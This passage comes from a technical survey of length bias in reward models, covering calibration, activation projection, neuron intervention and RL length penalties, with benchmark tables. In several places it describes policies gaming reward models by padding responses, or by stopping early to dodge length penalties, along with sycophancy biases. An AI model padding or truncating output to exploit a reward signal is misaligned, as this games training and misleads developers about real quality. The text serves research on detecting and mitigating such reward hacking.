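The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of such a correction, and preferences can't determine $\lambda$ either. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trained reward models with a different penalty on length dependence, at a range of strengths. Models trained with a stronger penalty ranked short responses higher. The paper treats this as a reduction in bias, but at some strength the penalty must create a bias toward brevity.

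### Scoring individual steps of a solution

Length bias also affects process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution rather than the whole answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, had a language model reword solution steps to be longer without changing their meaning, and the longer versions got higher scores. Their method combines a bias estimator with a length penalty:

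$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell$$

Here $r$ is the process reward model's score for the step, $b$ is the output of an estimator that takes a noisy version of the step as input, $\ell$ is the step's length, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Training reduces the correlation between $r$ and length, increases the correlation between $b$ and length, and fits $r\,\sigma(b)$ to predict whether the step is correct.

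The training labels mark steps as correct or incorrect, so they carry more information than preferences. They still don't determine $r$ and $b$ separately, because many combinations have the same product. Zheng and colleagues assume that bias consists of whatever can still be predicted from a noisy input, plus a fixed penalty per token.

The formula doesn't always subtract that bias. It equals $(r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\ell$, so a higher bias estimate raises the final score of any step that scores above $c$. With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, raising $\sigma(b)$ from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the first term from 0.24 to 0.32. The training loss also uses the squared correlation between $b$ and length, so the estimator may learn to rise or fall with length, and only the explicit penalty $\alpha\ell$ always lowers the scores of longer steps.

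In the main experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500. The process reward model then selected one solution per problem based on each solution's lowest-scoring step.

| Reward used for selection | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 44.8% | 556 |
| Estimator only, trained separately | 44.8% | 525 |
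| Estimator, joint training | 48.2% | 495 |
| Estimator, joint training and length penalty | 49.2% | 313 |

Joint training produces most of the accuracy gain, and the penalty most of the shortening. The accuracy gain depends heavily on which model writes the solutions. With two weaker models, the full method raised accuracy by only 0.2 and 1.0 points on the same problems.

### Verbosity as a rated attribute

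Raters can also score verbosity directly. HelpSteer, a dataset from NVIDIA, has separate human ratings of each response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on these ratings predicts one score per attribute, and a developer can decide how much weight to give each. This partly solves the identification problem, because verbosity has its own labels and doesn't have to be inferred from choices between responses.

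The helpfulness ratings may still favor long answers, however. ArmoRM, a reward model that combines many such attributes, handles this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\mathrm{verbosity}}$$

It chooses each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. With Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be $\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{\mathrm{verbosity}})/\mathrm{Var}(r_{\mathrm{verbosity}})$. If helpfulness rises by 0.3 points on average for each point of verbosity, the correction subtracts 0.3 times the verbosity score, whether the extra text was padding or useful detail. Separate ratings therefore measure how verbose a response is, but the amount to subtract from its helpfulness score still depends on an assumption, essentially the same one that ODIN makes.

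### Prompts that call for a longer answer

All the methods so far treat length the same way on every prompt. *Adaptive length bias mitigation* (ALBM), the method that Bu and colleagues propose, varies its weight instead. Like ODIN, it separates length from quality using a Pearson correlation, but it then adds a prompt analyzer that adjusts the reward to the prompt. In outline:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

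If the length score is 1 per 100 tokens and $w$ is −0.5 for the question about the Berlin Wall, padding the answer from 10 tokens to 210 lowers its reward by 1. If $w$ is 0.5 for the question about how a bill becomes law, adding 200 tokens to a response raises its reward by 1. A fixed weight cannot do both, so ALBM is designed to reward the right length for each prompt rather than to ignore length. Response-conditioned reward models have the same purpose but learn from prompts that state the desired length.

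This adaptation matters because a uniform correction that discourages padding on one prompt can discourage needed detail on another. Bu and colleagues report that ALBM reduces verbosity and improves overall response quality.

ALBM has had mixed results in other teams' experiments. In the PPO comparison by Li and colleagues, it averaged 63.9 on the nine benchmarks, slightly above the baseline's 62.8 and the product of experts' 63.1, and its responses were a little shorter than the baseline's. Zheng and colleagues applied it to the steps of mathematical solutions. For all three models that wrote solutions to the MATH500 problems, it selected longer and less accurate ones than the ordinary process reward model did. This was a harsh test, because ALBM was designed to judge whole answers to different kinds of prompts. But the result also shows how an adaptive weight can go wrong. If the analyzer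 treats mathematics as a subject that deserves long answers, it may reward padding there.

ALBM assumes that the value of length can be determined from the prompt. This is reasonable when a user explicitly asks for a detailed explanation. For other prompts, the analyzer needs evidence of which ones call for length, and if that evidence is raters' choices, the identification problem returns. Raters may choose longer answers to medical questions because those answers contain necessary warnings or because they look more authoritative, and their choices would be the same either way.

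### Evidence that could settle the split

Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two kinds of additional information can make it possible to recover the hidden factors behind quality. One is a measurement of the spurious attribute, such as length. If changes in length have a rich enough effect on the factors that depend on it, a model can recover the part of the text that is statistically independent of length. But if complete answers tend to be longer, completeness is not independent of length, and the method would discard it even if users value it.

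The other kind of information comes from having several raters. If each rater's judgments depend on a different set of factors, a model can recover the factors that all the raters share, provided that the judgments are a linear function of the factors and that raters and responses vary enough. The shared factors are quality only if every rater cares about every real component of it and no irrelevant factor influences all the raters. For example, if one rater likes long answers, another likes bullet points and both care about correctness, only correctness is shared.

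Ng and colleagues tested the version with a measured attribute on artificially biased datasets. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually appeared in the preferred response. When the phrase predicted the preferred response less reliably in the test data, their model's accuracy never fell below 63%, while an ordinary reward model's fell to 47%. They did not test length, which is a harder case for the approach based on several raters. That approach cannot distinguish a bias that every rater shares from a real preference, and most raters may like longer answers at least a little. Adding a few raters who dislike long answers would therefore help more than adding many who like them.

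## Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

The methods in the previous section all train a new reward model. A developer who has a finished one can leave its weights unchanged and correct either its output scores or its internal activations.

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character, but reward models use very different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried a penalty of 0.001 per character on many reward models. Eurus-RM-7b's scores spread over hundreds of points, so the penalty left the correlation between reward and length at 0.31. In another model, trained to avoid length bias, the correlation went from −0.04 to −0.30, so the penalty created a bias toward short responses.

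### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues instead estimate the correction from the reward model's own scores. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length $\ell$:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

If responses of every length are equally good on average, then any difference between the average scores at 400 and 1,600 characters must come from the length bonus. Subtracting the average score for a response's length from its own score removes that bonus.

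Few responses have exactly the same length, so the simplest version averages the scores of all responses within a window around the length in question. A narrow window gives a noisy average, and a wide one mixes lengths that may have different bonuses. This version sometimes failed badly. For one chat model used as a reward model, it lowered the RewardBench score from 71.5 to 49.9.

The better version is locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of the responses closest in length (the nearest third for large datasets, the nearest 90% for small ones) and takes the line's value at that length. Closer responses count for more. A response halfway to the edge of the neighborhood has a weight of $(1 - 0.5^3)^3 = 0.67$, and one 90% of the way there has a weight of 0.02. It then repeats the fit several times, giving less weight to responses whose scores are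 far from the curve, so that a few odd scores can't distort it.

With $\hat r(\ell)$ as the fitted value, the corrected difference between two responses is

$$\hat\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \gamma\,\big[\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1.

Suppose a 400-character response scores 1.0 and a 1,600-character response scores 1.5, while the fitted values at those lengths are 0.2 and 1.4. Before correction, the longer response leads by 0.5. At full strength ($\gamma = 1$), the scores become 0.8 and 0.1, and the shorter response leads by 0.7. The ranking reverses once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42, so a correction with $\gamma = 0.4$ would leave the longer response ahead.

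Everything depends on the assumption about quality, which Huang and colleagues state as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) \mid \ell_1, \ell_2\big] = 0$$

In the first section's example with the Berlin Wall and the legislative process, the method introduces a bias toward short answers into a scorer that had no length bias. The equal-content scorer averaged 0.5 on the short answers and 1 on the long ones, so after full correction the bare year scores 0.5 and the padded year 0, although the two had been tied. The full explanation still scores higher than the one-line stub, but by 0.5 instead of 1.

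Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when every prompt asks for a concise answer, and offer $\gamma$ as the remedy. But choosing $\gamma$ requires knowing how much quality varies with length, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

### What regression calibration achieved

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. Without correction, the average absolute rank correlation between reward and length was 0.29.

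| Correction | Average gain (points) | Average absolute correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 2.18 | 0.21 |
| Local averaging | 2.29 | 0.04 |
| Locally weighted regression | 2.93 | 0.02 |
| Regression plus fixed penalty | 3.11 | 0.02 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from combining the regression with a fixed penalty. The regression alone gained 2.93 points, and in the worst case it lost one. It changed little in models without a length bias, and it reversed more of a model's preferences the more strongly the model's scores depended on length, in either direction (a rank correlation of 0.84).

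RewardBench favors methods that push toward brevity, though, because always choosing the shorter response is right on 60% of the whole benchmark and 90% of its Chat Hard subset. The average gain was highest at $\gamma = 1.4$, a setting that deliberately goes past zero correlation with length. So part of the gain comes from matching the benchmark's bias toward short answers, and that part may not carry over to prompts where longer answers are better.

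The method needs little data. Fitting the curve on about 150 RewardBench pairs raised accuracy by 2.4 points, the same gain as fitting it on ten times as many pairs. The method uses no preference labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

In a second experiment, eight reward models with strong length bias ranked 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. AlpacaEval's length control can't be applied to reward scores in general, because it requires a record of which model wrote each response and which instruction it answers. Regression calibration needs neither, yet when Huang and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's verdicts, the resulting ranking agreed with Arena's about as well as the one from AlpacaEval's correction did.

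After the correction, the eight reward models' average rank correlation with Arena's ordinary August 2024 ranking rose only from 0.886 to 0.895, and it fell for two of them. The correlation with Arena's length-adjusted ranking rose for all eight, from an average of 0.853 to 0.921, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both rankings now have length regressed out. The more convincing result is that prompting a model to write longer or shorter answers changed its win rate much less. The relative spread fell from 21–38%, depending on the reward model, to 9–12%.

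Finally, Huang and colleagues had a language model write five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the language model on those pairs with DPO. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with the average number of characters in parentheses.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Fixed penalty | Regression |
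|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9 (1,967) | 41.8 (2,404) | 50.0 (1,989) | 51.4 (1,867) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM-Llama-8B | 23.9 (1,967) | 41.0 (2,438) | 48.4 (1,996) | 50.5 (1,858) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0 (1,521) | 62.8 (2,365) | 67.5 (1,491) | 69.5 (1,798) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM-Llama-8B | 47.0 (1,521) | 63.2 (2,106) | 66.3 (1,426) | 70.5 (1,780) |

Regression beats the original reward by 7 to 10 points, but the crude penalty provides most of that gain. DPO also lowered the policies' average on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and both corrections made this drop smaller. In the last row of the table, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original reward and to 58.3 with regression. The paper's main measure of policy quality also corrects for length, and the paper doesn't report raw win rates.

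### Projecting out a length direction

Regression calibration applies one curve to every prompt and uses only a response's length and score. Fein and colleagues instead correct the reward model's last hidden state $h$, before the reward head turns it into a score. They look for a direction in the space of hidden states that represents length and remove it from $h$.

They collect hidden states for verbose correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, and average each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction $p$. The correction is

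$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the setting they use for length, nothing remains of $h$ along $p$.

With a linear reward head, $r = w^{\top}h$, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$$

The factor $w^{\top}p$ is how much the head's score rises with movement in the length direction. If it is positive, the head favors verbosity, and the correction lowers the scores of verbose answers. If it is negative, the head penalizes verbosity and the correction raises those scores, and if it is zero, scores don't change. The same operation can therefore correct a bias toward long or short answers without anyone specifying which the model has.

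### Recent reward models that penalize verbosity

Fein and colleagues tested the projection on the grade-school math problems from the first section, where a correct answer can be longer or shorter and still be correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and drew one correct and one incorrect attempt. The two are about equally long on average, so length is of little help to a reward model in telling which is correct. Llama then rewrote the correct attempt to make it two to three times as long.

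The table gives the percentage of problems on which the reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after projection. An unbiased model should do equally well in both conditions.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | −11.8 → −3.0 |
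| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | −25.0 → −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | −7.5 → −5.5 |

DeBERTa, released in 2023, can't tell correct answers from wrong ones when they are about equally long. It does well when the correct answer is verbose only because it prefers long text. The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B picks the correct answer 81% of the time when that answer is concise, but when it is verbose, the model prefers the shorter wrong answer 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversed bias to how developers curated the models' training data. Bu and colleagues found the same overcorrection after balancing WebGPT, but these models are near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

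Some of the penalty could be deserved, because the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the verbose versions may have introduced mistakes or confusing digressions. These flaws seem unlikely to explain a 25-point gap, especially since the Skywork models lose much less on the same answers.

Projection closes most of the gap for three of the four newer models, with almost no loss of accuracy on concise answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement is too small to be statistically significant. For DeBERTa, projection removes the bias completely, but the model then performs no better than chance.

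### Costs of projection, and biases it could not remove

On RewardBench 2, which covers much more than math, the length projection lowered the average accuracy of the five models from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that it does no significant harm, but their test only rules out an average loss of 5 points or more. AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model that gained most on math, lost 1.9 points.

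On the same benchmark, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. It rose for the other four models, most of all for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.37 to 0.44. The projection moved these four further from zero correlation but made them treat correct answers more equally, so whether it improved them depends on which of the two is the goal.

The same technique also reduced other biases. Reward models penalize hedging, and adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average. Projection almost eliminated that penalty. It also reduced some models' tendency to score an answer higher because of its place in a list of options, but had little effect on other models.

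Projection did not fix sycophancy. In this test, the user suggests an answer, and the reward model should favor agreement only if the suggestion is right. On a broad knowledge test, projection reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%, but it also reduced agreement with right suggestions from 83% to 37%. On math questions, agreement with wrong suggestions increased. The direction separates agreeing from disagreeing, so removing it can't make the model favor agreement only when the suggestion is right.

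Fein and colleagues also found that reward models score text higher or lower depending on how typical it is of particular language models, with individual correlations ranging from about −0.2 to 0.4. They argue that this effect can't be removed using a single direction, because style is mixed with content in ways that vary by prompt.

To check that length is a simpler kind of bias, they trained a linear classifier to separate verbose from concise answers by their hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained a second one on what remained. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information a linear classifier could use. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B fell only from 1.0 to 0.77. The size of the drop doesn't predict very well how much projection will help. Skywork-Llama-8B fell to 0.59 but barely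 improved on math, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B improved a lot.

### Freezing individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) addresses several biases at once and works at a finer scale. Its method looks for neurons (single numbers among the network's internal activations) that track one of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt's wording, exclamation marks and bold text.

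For 500 examples from RewardBench, they record every neuron's activation at the last token and calculate its rank correlation with each feature. They select the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest, and choose a separate $k$ for each feature by a search on the same 500 examples. When the reward model later scores a response, these neurons are held at their median values, $m^*$:

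$$\hat\Delta = r(x,y_1;\,m^*) - r(x,y_2;\,m^*)$$

This is the controlled direct effect from the section on win rates, with chosen neurons as the mediator instead of length. It blocks only the part of length's influence that passes through those neurons.

The search selected 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in the 2-billion-parameter model GRM-Gemma-2B, but only 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX. Most neurons that track surface features sit in the early layers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, found the same for Markdown formatting. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and sets ten formatting features to zero. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style. Formatting is easier to target than length because stripping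 the Markdown from a response leaves its words unchanged, so the comparison pairs differ only in formatting.

### Neurons against a penalty and regression

Shinoda and colleagues compared their method against a fixed penalty and regression calibration. The differences are clearest on RM-Bench. In its Easy split, the better response in each pair also has the more elaborate style, while in its Hard split the better response has the plainer style. A reward model whose scores don't depend on style should do about equally well on both.

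| | Easy | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | +38.6 | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | +22.8 | 73.0% |
| Regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | −20.4 | 71.3% |
| Neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | +39.9 | 71.2% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, uncorrected | 86.7% | 45.7% | +41.0 | 68.0% |
| Fixed penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | +32.8 | 68.9% |
| Regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | +2.6 | 68.9% |
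| Neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% | +38.6 | 68.6% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their neuron method mostly preserves accuracy on the Easy split, while the other two corrections reduce it. But an uncorrected model does well on that split partly because of its bias, so a correction that works should lower its accuracy there. The neuron method avoids this trade-off mainly by changing very little. Regression almost exactly removes GRM-Gemma-2B's preference for elaborate responses but overcorrects FsfairX, which ends up preferring plain ones.

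The preference pairs that the reward models labeled for DPO show the same thing. FsfairX chose the longer response 63% of the time both before correction and with the neuron method, but 42% of the time with regression and 41% with the penalty. Regression calibration aims for zero correlation between length and reward across all prompts combined, and here it made the model favor the shorter of two responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues later found the same weakness when they re-evaluated regression and projection using best-of-N.

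The table below averages the trained policies' results over two language models (Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and the two reward models. In MT-Bench, a judge rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Reward used to label the pairs | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 47.4% | 53.3% | 2,068 | 7.79 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 47.9% | 1,616 | 7.72 |
| Regression | 50.9% | 50.4% | 1,807 | 7.71 |
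| Neurons | 49.6% | 54.6% | 2,052 | 7.80 |

The penalty and regression raise the length-controlled win rate and lower the raw one, as expected when responses get shorter and the judge favors longer ones. The neuron method raises both slightly with almost no change in length, so its benefit can't come from shorter responses, but it might come from the other four features. When Shinoda and colleagues left out the neurons for exclamation marks, the length-controlled win rate of one policy fell by 2.4 points, about as much as when they left out the neurons for length. With effects this small, some of the difference could also be noise.

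Huang and colleagues found that regression gave a higher length-controlled win rate than the fixed penalty in all four of their combinations. Shinoda and colleagues found the opposite in all four of theirs, even though two of the combinations use the same language model and reward model in both papers. Regression is more practical because it adapts to each reward model's scale, while a fixed penalty has to be retuned. But there is no good evidence that regression produces better policies than a well-chosen penalty.

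### Data, access and likely mistakes

| | Regression calibration | Activation projection | Neuron intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A few hundred scored responses, no labels | Long and short answers to the same questions, ideally equally correct | 500 labeled preference pairs, plus a search over settings |
| Access | Scores and lengths | The hidden state before the reward head | Activations throughout the network |
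| What it can remove by mistake | Any real quality that varies with length over the chosen prompts | Anything else that differs between the long and short answers, such as useful explanation | Whatever other information the frozen neurons carry |

Regression is the only method that works when a company's reward model service returns only scores. It is also the easiest method to get wrong without noticing, because it always brings the overall correlation between score and length close to zero, whether or not that correlation was a bias.

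Projection defines most clearly what should stay fixed, at least in mathematics, where the long and short answers are both correct. That advantage is smaller on open-ended prompts, where Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and built the length direction from the two longest and the two shortest. These responses may not be equally good. If the longest ones tend to be more complete, the direction also contains some completeness, and projection removes it along with the length.

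## Length penalties and normalization during reinforcement learning

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and charge the policy for length during training. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the response's length in tokens. This is the fixed penalty from the previous section, but the policy now changes in response to it, which makes $\alpha$ harder to choose. (DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so its length penalties go inside the loss.)

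### The price of a token

The coefficient determines how much extra reward an answer needs to offset added length. The toy reward model from the first section adds 0.41 for every 100 tokens, whatever they contain. Suppose it also adds 0.6 when an answer includes a step the user needs. A policy can extend an answer with 100 tokens of padding or 100 tokens that supply the step.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Gain from padding | Gain from the needed step |
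|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.41 | +1.01 |
| 0.20 | +0.21 | +0.81 |
| 0.41 | 0 | +0.60 |
| 1.20 | −0.79 | −0.19 |

A penalty of 0.20 halves the gain from padding, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy still multiplies the odds of the padded answer by about 8. A penalty of 1.20 makes the policy drop the step. Only a penalty of 0.41 removes the bias exactly, and nobody knows the corresponding value for a real reward model. That value also depends on the scale of the rewards. *ODIN* tried penalties of up to 0.1 per 100 tokens, while Lamparth and colleagues used 4 and 8, and their penalty made a policy overconfident.

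One could instead choose the coefficient that removes the linear correlation between reward and length, as ArmoRM does for verbosity:

$$\alpha = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are their standard deviations. All three change as the policy learns. Singhal and colleagues made the penalty proportional to $\sigma_r$, which adjusts for the scale of the rewards but not for the other two. Suppose that early in training $\rho = 0.5$, $\sigma_r = 1$ and $\sigma_\ell = 100$ tokens, so the right penalty is 0.50 per 100 tokens. Later, $\rho$ falls to 0.2, while $\sigma_r$ grows to 1.2 and $\sigma_\ell$ to 120 tokens. The right penalty is now 0.20 per 100 tokens, but scaling by $\sigma_r$ raises it to 0.60. *ODIN* raises this objection and uses a constant tuned by hand.

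A constant will overcharge long responses if the effect of length flattens out, as it did in FiMi-RM's learned curve.

Training can also adjust the length penalty's coefficient automatically. *LEASH* (2026) raises it when responses exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter. The method cut the average reasoning length of two small models by 60% while keeping their performance competitive. The developer still has to choose the target length but no longer has to guess the coefficient.

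### ODIN's tuning study

Other training settings also affect length, and *ODIN* tested how much a developer can achieve by tuning them. The PPO search consisted of 324 combinations of three learning rates, four KL penalty strengths, three PPO clipping settings, three reward limits and three sizes for the batch of responses collected between updates. Some runs with the weakest KL penalty were never finished.

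The paper again compared the best win scores reached at each average length. These scores form the upper edge of a plot of score against length, and a real improvement raises that edge.

A stronger KL penalty prevented excessive growth in length, but it kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered the policy's win score. PPO's clipping limits how much the policy gains from changing a response's probability in one round of updates. Tightening the clipping raised the edge by about 2.5 points.

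Reward clipping sets any reward above a limit $c$ to $c$ and any below $-c$ to $-c$. With $c = 2$, an answer that scores 2.5 and a padded version that scores 2.9 both count as 2, so the padding earns no extra reward, but neither would an error correction that raised the score by the same amount. In the experiments, a suitable limit improved win scores near the starting length, while a limit of 1 kept ReMax from learning effectively.

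The settings also interacted. With reward clipping on, the strength of the KL penalty hardly mattered near the starting length, and the tightest and loosest PPO clipping both did better than the middle setting. Training on responses from a slightly older version of the policy tended to make responses longer, even though it should have made exploitation harder. *ODIN* found no simple rule for tuning these settings together.

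The linear length penalty improved the Pareto front of evaluation score against response length for both PPO and ReMax, but by less than ODIN's quality head did. *ODIN* suggests that the gain was smaller because a linear penalty can remove only a linear relationship. *ODIN* also reports that Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards and left out responses above a length threshold, but responses still grew longer than the starting model's, and rewards fell.

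### Caps and cut-off responses

Training runs usually set a maximum response length, and the effect of this cap depends on how the cut-off responses are treated. Overlong filtering leaves them out of the update, so the policy isn't penalized for exceeding the cap. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that this filtering improves results on reasoning-heavy benchmarks. If the cut-off responses stay in, they usually score badly because they lack an ending, and the policy learns to finish sooner. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained two models on a learned reward with a cap of 12,000 tokens and no filtering, and found that this encouraged shorter responses.

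DAPO, a variant of GRPO, makes the cap more gradual. Its penalty is zero until a response nears the limit, then grows linearly to 1. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), this is meant to reduce the training noise caused by badly chosen rewards for cut-off responses.

A length cap is the same for every prompt, so it lowers scores most on hard ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared reasoning models trained with caps against one trained with ordinary GRPO. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 41.0, compared with 34.8 for an 8,000-token cap and 32.5 for a 4,000-token cap. On the easier MATH500 problems, the three scores were within about a point of each other, though the model with the 8,000-token cap used half as many tokens as the uncapped model and the one with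 the 4,000-token cap used a quarter as many.

### Dividing the loss by response length

The training algorithm can favor length even if the reward does not. GRPO gives each response in a group an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean $\mu$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The original GRPO loss averages over the $\ell_i$ tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so each token gets a weight of $A_i/\ell_i$. In effect, this trains the policy to maximize $A_i/\ell_i$ instead of $A_i$.

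Suppose two wrong answers, one of 500 tokens and one of 5,000, both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length turns these advantages into −0.002 and −0.0002, so the long answer is discouraged only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the short ones get more encouragement. On problems that the policy often gets wrong, the division therefore favors long wrong answers. With a learned reward, it favors long responses among those that score below their group's average.

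*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's division by response length so that every token carries its full advantage. This removes the algorithm's own incentive for long wrong answers, but it can't fix a reward that favors length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also omits the division from its GRPO objective, yet the policy's response length still doubled in its chat experiment.

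Dr. GRPO also removes the division by $\sigma$. That division can make a length penalty much stronger than intended. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and have a reward of 0, only the penalty distinguishes them. Dividing by $\sigma$ then cancels the coefficient, so a penalty of 0.001 per 100 tokens produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1 per 100 tokens. The shortest wrong answer gets a large positive advantage, much as if it had been correct.

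### Penalties relative to the group

GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so a length penalty can depend on each response's length relative to the others rather than on a fixed standard. A 900-token answer then receives no extra penalty on a prompt where every answer is about that long.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* calls its method group relative length control. The policy writes 16 responses per prompt, and a reward model compares them in pairs and scores each from 1 to 5. Response length grew rapidly during this training, but mostly in the reasoning before the answer, which isn't shown to the reward model. NVIDIA therefore doesn't consider this growth to be reward hacking. A reward model with no length bias wouldn't have prevented it, because longer reasoning raised the policy's reward and the extra length wasn't penalized.

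The length control gives each response a weight

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

which is 1 for the shortest response in the group and 0 for the longest. It subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward. Reasoning and answer each get their own term. For four answers of 200, 300, 400 and 1,100 tokens, the adjustments are +0.17, +0.11, +0.06 and −0.33.

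The shortest and longest answers in a group always end up 0.5 apart, even if their lengths are 200 and 210 tokens. The penalty per token therefore varies from group to group and can be very high when the answers have similar lengths.

The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer in the group can each add a further 0.5 to a response's score, but only if that score was in roughly the top fifth of the group before the length adjustment. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy, but doesn't report the effects of the penalty and the bonus separately.

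A newer NVIDIA model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), also became much more verbose during reinforcement learning. Raising the group-relative penalties and turning off overlong filtering curbed this. Alternately tightening and loosening both controls then improved accuracy while verbosity stayed lower. The finished model beat its starting model on 20 of 21 benchmarks and used fewer tokens on average, though NVIDIA didn't measure how much the length controls contributed. Having to keep changing the penalties is further evidence that no single coefficient is right for a whole training run.

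### Charging for length only after success

When a program can check the answers, a length penalty that always applies may teach the policy to stop before solving the problem. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large fixed penalty can make a model collapse into short, wrong outputs, while a small one may barely shorten outputs. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same danger, since a model can reduce its penalty by stopping early.

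The usual remedy is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared a length reward for correct answers with one for all answers on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave higher accuracy and, less obviously, shorter outputs. The paper's explanation is that rewarding short wrong answers makes them look about as good as long correct ones, which weakens the pressure to shorten the correct ones.

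Other methods apply a length penalty only when the model as a whole is accurate enough. Short-RL turns its penalty off when accuracy in a batch drops, and ASRR applies one only after the model reaches a target accuracy. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes one run that does nearly the opposite, penalizing length only in responses at or below their group's mean reward. The penalty starts at 32,768 tokens and grows to 0.25 over the next 16,384. Because shorter failures are not penalized, the penalty does not encourage the policy to end attempts early, but it does lower the reward for very long failures.

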